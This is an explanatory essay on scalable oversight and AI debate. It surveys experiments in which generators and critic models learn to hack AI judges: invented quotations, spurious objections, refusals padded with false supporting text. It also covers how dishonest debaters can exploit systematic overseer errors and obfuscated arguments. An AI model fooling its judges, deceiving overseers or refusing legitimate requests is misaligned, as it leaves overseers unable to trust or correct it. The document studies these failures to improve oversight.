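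The stability after the peak matters more in practice, as Kenton and colleagues also argue. A developer with an answer key can stop training at the peak, but a developer who needs an AI judge usually has no answer key. She would see only the reward, which keeps rising while accuracy falls. (Debate training also took more steps to reach its peak, partly because Kenton and colleagues used a learning rate four times lower to keep the two roles stable.)

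Judge hacking also seems to generalise more easily than mathematical skill. When Kenton and colleagues cut the training set to a fifth of its size, the model trained on the answer key did much worse on new problems than on familiar ones, while the model trained on the judge's verdicts lost much less of its reward. They suggest that the judge may have the same weakness on every question, whereas a mathematical technique helps with only some.

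### A judge with fewer than fifty words

In a further experiment, Kenton and colleagues turned off the judge's step-by-step reasoning and limited its response to fewer than fifty words. The generator hacked this judge faster. A critic slowed the decline in the judge's accuracy, and a rebuttal slowed it further. With the rebuttal, the generator almost matched the accuracy it had reached with a critic and the full-strength judge. The rebuttal had made no difference with the full-strength judge, whose verdicts had stayed accurate without it.

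The weakened judge has a time gap as defined here, because its knowledge and trained skills are unchanged and its performance recovers when it gets the tokens back. Arnesen and colleagues hoped that debate would reveal flaws that a judge misses through lack of "expertise, care, or time", and of these three, the handicap directly removes only time.

Like other caps on a model's tokens, though, the limit also restricts the inferences the judge can make. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) compared judges with and without explicit reasoning and found that reasoning substantially improved accuracy on mathematics and code, but helped little or even did harm on simpler evaluations. Some of the errors a judge makes on mathematics while the limit is in place will therefore resemble those of a less able judge.

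The judge's other errors seem to come more from haste. The critic often won by inventing quotations from the solution or falsely claiming that the generator had misread the problem. Comparing a quotation with the solution takes no mathematical skill, so a judge with a little more time or reasoning might have caught the invented quotations.

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) varied the judge's reasoning more gradually. They trained small judges to imitate the scores that a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, gave to answers to everyday requests. Then they trained other models against the small judges and had the larger model score the results. The agreement statistic in the table reaches 100 when two judges always give the same score.

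| Small judge | Average reasoning | Agreement with the larger judge | Result of training against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, low effort | 43 tokens | 79.9 | more hacking than at medium effort |
| 8B, medium effort | 200 tokens | 86.0 | better, but below high effort |
| 8B, high effort | 982 tokens | 89.3 | larger judge's scores kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning not copied from the larger judge | not given | 86.0 | hacking |
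| 14B, no reasoning, with grading criteria | none | 89.7 | hacking |

The 14B judge agreed with the larger judge as closely as any other judge in the table, but training against it still led to hacking. Agreement on a fixed set of answers therefore poorly predicted how the judge would perform in training. Increasing the size of judges that did not reason only delayed the hacking.

Liu and colleagues trained a separate judge at each level of effort, on reasoning of matching length. The trend across the first three rows may therefore reflect differences in the judges' skill as well as a closing time gap. The fourth row supports this reading, because its judge could reason at length but had never learned from the larger judge's reasoning, and the trained models still hacked it.

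Even in the best result in the table, the larger judge's scores kept rising because the trained model had learned to fool that judge too. It declined requests and surrounded the refusals with false text in support of them. One 8-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. With more reasoning, the small judge imitated the larger one more closely and shared its weaknesses.

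A researcher could separate the effects of haste from those of lack of ability by training one model against a strong judge on a short budget and another against a less able judge on a full budget, after matching the two judges' initial accuracy. The strong judge would then regrade both models' answers on its full budget. If it caught most of the errors it had missed on the short budget, the time gap caused those misses. If it still approved them, the model had learned to make errors that the judge misses even with more time.

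### When the critic hacks the judge

The critic gets a higher reward whenever the judge rejects a solution, even a correct one. In preliminary runs without a length limit, critiques grew longer, the critic won almost every debate, and the generator's accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues attribute this to the judge's bias towards long answers. They contained the problem by limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalising any excess, but did not limit private reasoning. At 150 words the critic was more aggressive and occasionally dominated, but the generator's accuracy remained stable.

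Telling the critic to be honest didn't work. One prompt instructed it to confirm correct solutions and warned against misleading the judge, but late in training it rarely conceded that a solution was correct. It behaved the same way as a critic told to find the strongest case against the solution. Some of its objections identified real gaps, and others were quibbles about the problem's wording.

A word limit on critiques suits a judge who is short of time better than one who reasons poorly. A short critique can direct a capable but hurried judge to the faulty step, but a judge who can't follow that step may need a longer explanation than the limit allows. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the limit can prevent the critic from explaining a subtle error clearly.

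In a post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton argue that a dishonest critic is mostly acceptable, because developers would keep only the generator's first answer at deployment. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer, who argues the case regardless of the truth. The comparison works only if the judge can withstand the lawyer's arguments, and they admit that the critic's tactics don't inspire confidence. They also suspect that a model trained hard enough against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find its flaws unless something in the process prevents it.

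Wells and colleagues (2026) got a more mixed result from a similar experiment. According to Kenton and colleagues, debate training made the generator more accurate, but the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections, and judge hacking got worse. Kenton and colleagues note that the starting model could already solve most of the easier problems Wells and colleagues used, and the judge could already assess most of the solutions. They think this led Wells and colleagues to limit the debaters' reasoning to 768 tokens. That limit gives the debaters less reasoning, when the judge should be the one with less, and narrows the debaters' advantage over the judge.

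A generator can improve while its judge gets worse, possibly because a critic who invents faults mainly makes the judge reject right answers. Egashira and colleagues found systematic errors of that kind much less harmful to training than approving wrong answers. If the judge approves only 30% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, *J* is still 0.25, and the generator is still rewarded more often for being right. If the critic wins nearly every debate, as in the runs without word limits, *J* is close to zero and the generator learns little from the verdicts. This could reconcile the two sets of results, though the experiments differ in too many ways to be sure. A judge who approves only 30% of right answers would still be a bad overseer, because she would reject most good work.

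Researchers also disagree about whether the critic needs training. In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) imitated training by generating many answers and keeping those that did best with a weaker judge. Where this led to judge hacking, extra rounds of debate reduced it, but optimising the critic as well as the generator had no measurable further benefit. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs, however, a fixed critic worked no better than no critic. Selecting among a model's answers is a weaker form of optimisation than training the model, and a fixed critic may be enough only when the optimisation is weak.

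Kenton and colleagues also tried using the answer key to reward the critic. With the generator fixed, they first trained the critic to classify solutions as right or wrong, which it learned to do reasonably well. They then rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, but progress was slow despite the critic's ability to recognise wrong answers. They suggest that the judge's votes may have been too noisy to learn from, or that the judge may have been too resistant to changing its verdict.

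## Which gap matters most for overseeing superhuman AI

No experiment shows directly which gap will do the most harm once AI systems do work beyond every human, because nobody could check the overseers' judgments. Arguments for the importance of each gap rest on guesses about what those systems will be like and, for debate, on some mathematics.

### Too many decisions to review

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Dario Amodei and colleagues described scalable oversight as a research problem. In their account, people could evaluate an AI system's behaviour well given enough time and effort, but developers could provide that for only a small part of what the system did. On this view, the time gap matters most.

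The argument has become more persuasive now that AI agents do large amounts of work on their own. Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day that need approval. Reviewing each for five minutes would take about 104 people working eight-hour days, and reviewing each for an hour would take 1,250. An expert might understand any one of those actions after a week, but the company has to limit the review time per action, and harmful actions will get through if their faults take longer than the limit to find. Researchers who hold this view also expect the first dangerous systems to be only somewhat more capable than people. They find it implausible that people could spend the whole project's budget examining a harmful action by such a system and still miss the harm.

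Figures on how much AI work people review have begun to appear. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), Pan and colleagues studied 86 deployed AI systems and found that 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% relied mainly on human evaluation. In another evaluation, two systems differed by only 0.3 points in accuracy when working alone, but people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's to reach the same reliability target. So a system's accuracy can be a poor guide to how much human review it will need. These figures don't include minutes per review, which we would need to estimate how many missed errors a longer review would catch.

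The weakness of the time view is that more time doesn't always help. UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, gives the example of judges who can't tell from reading code whether or how it will run. Some of them need a computer to run it on, or a programming course, more than they need extra time to read it.

### Halving a dispute

In theory, debate could make the time gap very small. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) showed how two debaters can narrow a long disagreement by repeatedly halving it.

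Suppose the online shop's refund program runs for 1,024 steps. One debater, Alice, says it pays the customer once, and the other, Bob, says it pays twice. The reviewer has to decide who is right but has no time to trace every step.

Both debaters agree on what the program's memory contains at the start. Alice now states what it contains after 512 steps. If she is wrong, Bob disputes the first half of the run. If she is right, he accepts her statement and disputes the second half. Either way, the disputed half starts from a state that both accept and ends in one that Bob rejects. Alice then states what the memory contains in the middle of that half, Bob again chooses a side, and so on:

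$$1{,}024 \to 512 \to 256 \to 128 \to 64 \to 32 \to 16 \to 8 \to 4 \to 2 \to 1$$

After ten halvings, one step is left, and the reviewer checks it. If Alice's original answer was false, Bob can always choose a half that contains an error, so the last step will be wrong. If her answer was true, she can tell the truth throughout, and whichever step Bob ends on will be correct. At three minutes a step, the reviewer would need 51 hours to trace the whole program. She now needs three minutes for the last step, plus the time to follow ten exchanges. A program twice as long would add only one exchange.

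Irving and colleagues also generalize this result. They model the judge as an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. With perfect debaters, such a judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

The debaters in this result have unlimited computing power. The disputed process also can't involve chance, because Alice could then pick a series of "random" outcomes that are each plausible but almost impossible together. The judge must be able to check whichever step remains, so halving helps a judge who is short of time but not one who can't understand that step.

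*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) relaxed the requirement for unlimited computing power. In its protocols, an honest debater can win with a polynomial number of steps, even against a dishonest opponent who uses exponentially many. But the debaters have to write out the complete argument in terms a human could judge. For the refund program, that would mean explaining every piece of the code in advance.

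### The cost of looking in the right place

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculate how little of a debate a judge has to read. In one version, Alice writes down the result of every logic gate in a computation, and Bob gives the address of a gate where she made a mistake. The judge reads the address, the gate's output and its two inputs. For a computation with *s* gates, the number of bits she reads is at most

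$$\log_2 s + 3$$

With 1,024 gates, the formula gives 13 bits, ten of which are the address. For an input of a million bits, Brown-Cohen and colleagues say the judge needs only around 20 queries, however hard the problem. This is optimistic, because 20 is roughly the minimum for any problem in which every bit of the input matters. If checking the debate in full took a circuit with a million cubed gates, the formula's upper limit would be 63 bits, which is still very little for the judge to read.

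Queries take different amounts of human time, though. Reading one bit takes a second, whereas deciding whether a paragraph is misleading might take all afternoon. The judge in this model also never makes a mistake.

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) models a person who questions a single AI system about a claim, sometimes makes mistakes when checking it, and accepts it after enough checks have passed. For instance, a conference organiser can test whether a schedule is free of conflicts by checking randomly chosen requirements. Each extra check makes her less likely to accept a bad schedule but more likely to reject a good one by mistake. If she has a 98% chance of doing each check correctly, and any mistake makes her reject the schedule, she will accept a perfect schedule 82% of the time with ten checks and only 36% of the time with fifty.

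Zhang and colleagues show that several small checks can beat one large check for the same total effort if splitting the work makes each part easy enough, which it may not. They describe experiments from 2020 in which William Saunders and colleagues gave each judge a single step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments but often disagreed about individual steps, and their combined verdicts were unreliable.

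Irving and colleagues were more hopeful about single steps. They imagine a dispute about a proof thousands of pages long in a field the judge has never studied. The debaters might narrow it to the claim that the "free functor" is unique because it is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, and forgetful functors and left adjoints are both unique. Someone who knows none of these terms can still see that the conclusion follows. But Irving and colleagues weren't sure that people are good at checking statements full of words they don't understand, or that an opponent would always notice a flaw hidden in such a statement.

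### Hard to find, quick to check

A recent mathematical result shows that work can be superhuman without leaving any gap in checking. The Jacobian conjecture concerned maps built from polynomials. It claimed that if such a map can be reversed near every point, then it can be reversed everywhere. The question had been open for decades. In July 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample in three dimensions and credited the AI system Claude Fable with work leading to it:

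$$F(x,y,z)=\begin{pmatrix}(1+xy)^3z+y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy)\\ y+3x(1+xy)^2z+3xy^2(4+3xy)\\ 2x-3x^2y-x^3z\end{pmatrix}$$

The more surprising half of the claim is that the map can't be reversed everywhere. A reader who can multiply fractions can check this, because the points (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) both go to (−1/4, 0, 0). The other half takes some calculus to check. It requires a quantity called the Jacobian determinant to be non-zero at every point, and here it always equals −2.

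In his blog post *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao called this verification extremely quick. Finding the map was harder. For a polynomial map of this size, 1,329 coefficients of the determinant must be zero, and Tao thought a brute-force search would be highly unlikely to succeed. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz also checked the map with proof-checking software in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026), an entry dated the day of the announcement.

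This supports the view that people can oversee systems that are far better than they are at finding answers. It is a favourable case, however, because a single example disproves a claim about all maps. Suppose *H*(*q*, *x*) means that the judge accepts *x* as an answer to question *q*. The difference between showing an example and defending a plan is then

$$\exists x\; H(q,x) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \exists x\,\forall y\; H(q,x,y)$$

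The formula on the left requires one thing that the judge can check, while the one on the right requires an answer *x* that survives every possible objection *y*. "This program has a security flaw" is a claim of the first kind, because one successful attack proves it. "This program has no security flaw" is of the second kind, because the reviewer must rule out every attack. Approving an AI system's work usually means making a claim of the second kind.

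Irving and colleagues illustrate the harder kind with a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska, and Bob proposes Bali, which is warmer. Alice says the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes two weeks. The first three statements are each easy to understand, but a judge who felt sure after any of them would have decided too early.

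Checking a result can also be much easier than understanding it. Tao's post explains the counterexample in terms of multiplying simple polynomials, but he still had no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for one of the coincidences it depends on. Mathematicians can accept the counterexample without that explanation. An overseer approving a plan for a power station would be in a worse position, because she needs to know what else the plan might cause.

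### Flaws that neither debater can find

The case for the reasoning gap begins with a weakness in the halving method, which requires Bob to know which half contains the error. Beth Barnes pointed out in 2020 that a dishonest debater can keep Bob from knowing this by using an *obfuscated argument*, a long argument that both debaters know is wrong somewhere, though neither can find the mistake.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) explains this with prime numbers. Alice claims that a huge number is prime, when it is actually the product of two large primes. A quick test proves that it isn't prime, but no one knows an efficient way to find its factors. Alice divides the numbers below it into intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but he would have to factor the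 number to say which. Whichever interval he picks, Alice divides it again. If Bob has to guess at each of ten halvings and there is only one mistake, he will find it on average once in 1,024 attempts.

A judge could learn to distrust this particular argument because the factors are obviously hard to find, but the problem also arose in debates between people about ordinary physics questions. For every question they studied, the researchers could construct a wrong argument that wasn't noticeably different from a right one. Honest arguments can also be long and depend on every step, and an honest debater can't always prove that hers contains no mistake. Whether the argument is right or wrong, the judge hears one side say that it is probably sound and the other say that it probably isn't, and nearly every step she checks is correct.

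Defenders of the time view can reply that the judge isn't reasoning badly, since she can check each step and could check all 1,024 in 51 hours. That's true, but the debate was supposed to save her that time, and a dishonest debater can make the argument too long for anyone to check in full. A judge who understood the subject might also see a shorter way to the answer. The physicists in those debates sometimes distrusted an approach because similar ones had gone wrong before, but they couldn't turn this experience into steps that a layperson could check.

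### Estimating instead of pointing

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose *prover-estimator debate*, in which Bob doesn't have to find the flaw. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims, and Bob estimates how likely each is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge. Alice gains only when she is right about the direction of Bob's error, and gains more when the error is larger.

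Suppose Alice has ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true one, so Bob's estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If she does the same at the next level, he is off by about one point. She therefore gains very little from an argument whose flaw she can't find herself.

The method has two main assumptions. An honest Alice must know the answer to every subclaim in her argument, and the argument must be *stable*. If each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most ε, then

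$$P(\text{the conclusion changes}) \le \rho\,\varepsilon$$

for some fairly small number ρ. Suppose a drug works if most studies support it, and two-thirds of them do. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, which makes ρ equal to 4. A proof that needs all 100 of its lemmas is much less stable. One false lemma is enough to break it, so ρ is 100, and the method saves nothing compared with checking every lemma.

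Prover-estimator debate works best for arguments that combine many pieces of independent evidence, and worst for long chains of deduction. If the prover can't find a stable argument for a true claim, the protocol rejects the claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as making the protocol less useful but not less safe. An overseer would reject some correct superhuman work, but wouldn't have to accept work she can't tell from a well-hidden mistake.

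It may be difficult to train models this way. The honest prover's guaranteed reward is

$$\frac{1}{\rho^{\,d+1}}$$

where *d* is the number of levels in the debate. With ρ = 4 and five levels, the guarantee is 1/4,096, although the last round alone can pay as much as 1. A training signal that small could easily disappear in the noise. The proof's bound on Bob's computation also grows about eightfold with each extra subclaim per round, so Alice can't divide her argument into many parts at once. Both figures are worst-case guarantees, and real debates might go better. An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because of the way it defined stability, and three of the researchers later found and corrected the mistake.

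*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) handles the same class of problems with simpler rules. Bob can either choose a subclaim to dispute or show that Alice's argument depends too delicately on its parts, in which case she loses. Suppose her claim is true if most of 99 papers support it, and she says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 don't support it, so Bob has about a one-in-four chance of finding one by picking at random. If she says that only 50 do, one bad paper could overturn the claim and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it, so he objects that her argument is too delicate.

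If each paper in turn depended on 99 pieces of evidence, a full check would take 9,801 judgments. With ρ = 4 at both levels, Bob would catch a false claim at least once in 16 debates on average, and 50 independent debates would have a 96% chance of catching it. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it treats human judgment as a black box and uses people's verdicts without any information about how they reach them. Researchers would therefore need to learn something about how people judge to do better on delicate arguments.

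The examples about papers assume that the papers' errors are independent, which is often false in practice. If 40 of the 66 papers used the same faulty data, those 40 are all wrong together. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, an essay on using AI to do alignment research, says that existing protocols lack a good way to combine correlated evidence. A judge could be told about the shared data, but she would still need to work out how much the 66 papers prove together.

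### Knowledge that no document contains

Verified quotations can't convey what a superhuman system has learned from millions of examples. Paul Christiano calls knowledge that we can't easily check or extract from a model *inaccessible information*.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets a demanding standard for closing this gap. Under *informed oversight*, the overseer would know everything the system "knew" when it produced an output, and would approve only outputs that are good in light of that knowledge. This includes rules of thumb that training has built into the system and that the system itself can't explain, much as people can't always explain their unconscious biases. (It doesn't include side effects that the system hadn't foreseen either, which need other precautions.)

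A future knowledge gap is hard to simulate by this standard, because nobody can give the judge a rule of thumb that is spread across a network's weights, as a restoration test would require.

In the first debate experiments, Irving and colleagues wanted to study systems that reason better than their judge. Most systems in 2018 were weaker than people, so the researchers instead gave the debaters more information than the judge. Two debaters saw a handwritten digit, while the judge, a small neural network, saw only the pixels they revealed. The judge was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels and 88.9% of the time when the debaters chose the six. A debater can't lie about a pixel, just as it can't invent a verified quotation, so the experiment didn't test knowledge that the judge has to take on trust.

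In 2021, Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described the harder problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Thieves take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The system's internal model of the room includes the theft, but people watching the screen see a diamond. Developers could use cases where they know the truth to train the system to answer questions about the vault. It might learn to answer from its internal model, or to predict what a person watching the screen would say. Both methods give the same answers in every case the developers can check, and differ only when the camera image has misled everyone.

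Neither more time with the video nor better reasoning about what it shows would help those people, so the knowledge gap looks like the hardest of the three to close. It is less clear how common such cases will be, because a guard can walk into the vault, and in many fields people can get the information the system is withholding from another source.

One proposal is to get the knowledge into writing. When Filan (2021) interviewed Barnes about debate, they discussed how a technique called *imitative generalisation* could supplement it. Developers search for a set of notes, *z*, that people find believable and that help them predict the right answers in known cases:

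$$z^* = \arg\max_z \Big[\log P(z) + \sum_i \log P_{\text{human}}(y_i \mid x_i, z)\Big]$$

Here *P*(*z*) is how plausible people find the notes, and the sum measures how well people who use the notes predict each answer $y_i$ from its question $x_i$. People then use the same notes on new questions. For instance, if a model can predict which machines will fail, its notes might describe the sounds a worn bearing makes. An engineer could use them without having heard a million recordings.

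Writing down a model's knowledge might produce more notes than anyone could read, and people would then need AI systems to explain the notes or argue about them. The knowledge gap would become a time gap, or a reasoning gap if the notes were too difficult. That would still be progress, because debate might help with written notes but can't do much with an intuition that nobody has written down.

Overseers could also ignore the reasons and judge a system by its results. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Christiano described an AI system that recommends a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with an argument about physics that nobody can follow. People can build the accelerator and see what happens, or refuse and permanently give up much of what AI could do for them. Building it is a reasonable test if a failure costs only money, but not if the design could do irreversible harm.

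Over the next few years, the time gap will probably be the most common reason for missed errors, because AI agents already do more work than people can read. Companies can reduce this gap by paying for more review, and debate may help. But more spending would not currently give them a reliable way to find out what the guard in the vault example knows.

### Mistakes that a system can aim for

Some researchers worry less about which gap causes an overseer's mistakes than about whether an AI system can exploit them. In the halving method, for example, a dishonest Alice can describe the program's run truthfully up to a step of her choice, misstate that step, and continue consistently from there. Suppose the judge can correctly check 1,023 of the 1,024 steps but always misjudges the other one. The judge's average accuracy is 99.9%, but Alice will win every time if a mistake at that step produces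 the answer she wants.

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* notes that both UK AISI's safety case for debate and Anthropic's research agenda identify systematic human error as a weak point. A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. AISI's, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), rests on four claims: that the system has become good at debate, that being good at debate makes it mostly honest, that it won't become much less honest after release, and that its users can tolerate some errors. Systematic errors threaten the second claim, because a system could become good at debate by learning what its judges get wrong. They also weaken the fourth, because a business might tolerate one random error in a thousand, but not one the system can produce whenever it is useful.

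The proofs about debate offer little protection against systematic errors in human judgment. Zhang and colleagues point out that these proofs generally treat human judgments as the definition of a correct answer. If people consistently misjudge a certain kind of claim, their mistake counts as the correct answer, and an "honest" debater wins by agreeing with it.

In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues attribute the difficulty of supervising AI to the pace, scale and opacity of its actions. They add that systems that solve expert-level problems also fail in unintuitive ways. Pace and scale leave reviewers too little time, and opacity hides information they need. Unintuitive failures make both problems worse, because reviewers with little time look first where a person would have made a mistake.

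The source of a systematic error still matters because it determines the remedy. Reviewers who always skip the last page need more time or an instruction to start on a random page, while reviewers who all believe the same outdated fact need the correction. Errors of reasoning may be harder to remove, since people can keep making them even when they have all the facts and plenty of time. Irving and colleagues discuss one example, *belief bias*, which is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion seems true instead of whether it follows from the premises.

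They suggest using a majority vote of randomly chosen judges. This helps only with blind spots that most people don't share. If one person in five has a blind spot, a system that exploits it will persuade a single random judge 20% of the time but a majority of three only about 10% of the time. If four in five people have it, voting raises the system's success rate from 80% to about 90%.

### When each model judges the next

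All these arguments assume that the overseer will be a person. In their work on debate training, Kenton and colleagues describe another possibility, in which developers use each generation of models to judge the next during training. They call this a natural way for highly capable AI development to proceed. In that case, a weaker model in an experiment is the real overseer rather than a substitute for one.

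The gap that matters then is the one between a model and its successor. The older model may lack facts from recent years, reason somewhat less well and have a smaller computing budget, all at once. Experiments with a broad capability gap would reproduce this situation closely, though they are hard to interpret as evidence about people. One of Elasky and colleagues' pairings, in which Claude Opus 4.5 judged Opus 4.6, came close to it, and debate helped there. In summarizing their results, they say that debate helped weak judges above a certain threshold of capability. If the threshold stays where it is, future judges should all be above it. But it may rise as debaters become more capable, and five pairings are too few to show whether it does.

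The main objection is that people only oversee the first model in the chain. If each generation independently has a 95% chance of overseeing the next one successfully, a chain of ten succeeds 60% of the time. Estimates from games are less encouraging. Engels and colleagues' *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* models skill at oversight as a line with a plateau at each end, because a model that is too weak gains nothing from small improvements and one that has mastered the task can't get any better. According to a summary by IAIFI, an American institute for research on AI and physics, oversight succeeded 51.7% of the time in debate and 10% of the time in a game about auditing code. Because the games are simple, these results are better evidence of how widely success varies between tasks than of how a real chain of models would perform.

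A chain may also pass on its mistakes. If one generation rewards a certain kind of bad argument, the next may learn to produce such arguments and later approve them as a judge. Disagreements between generations would eventually reveal independent errors but might not reveal inherited ones.

People could look for wrong verdicts by rejudging a random sample. If one verdict in a thousand is wrong, they would need to rejudge about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of including at least one wrong verdict. At five minutes each, that would take 250 hours, and they would still have to recognise the mistake.
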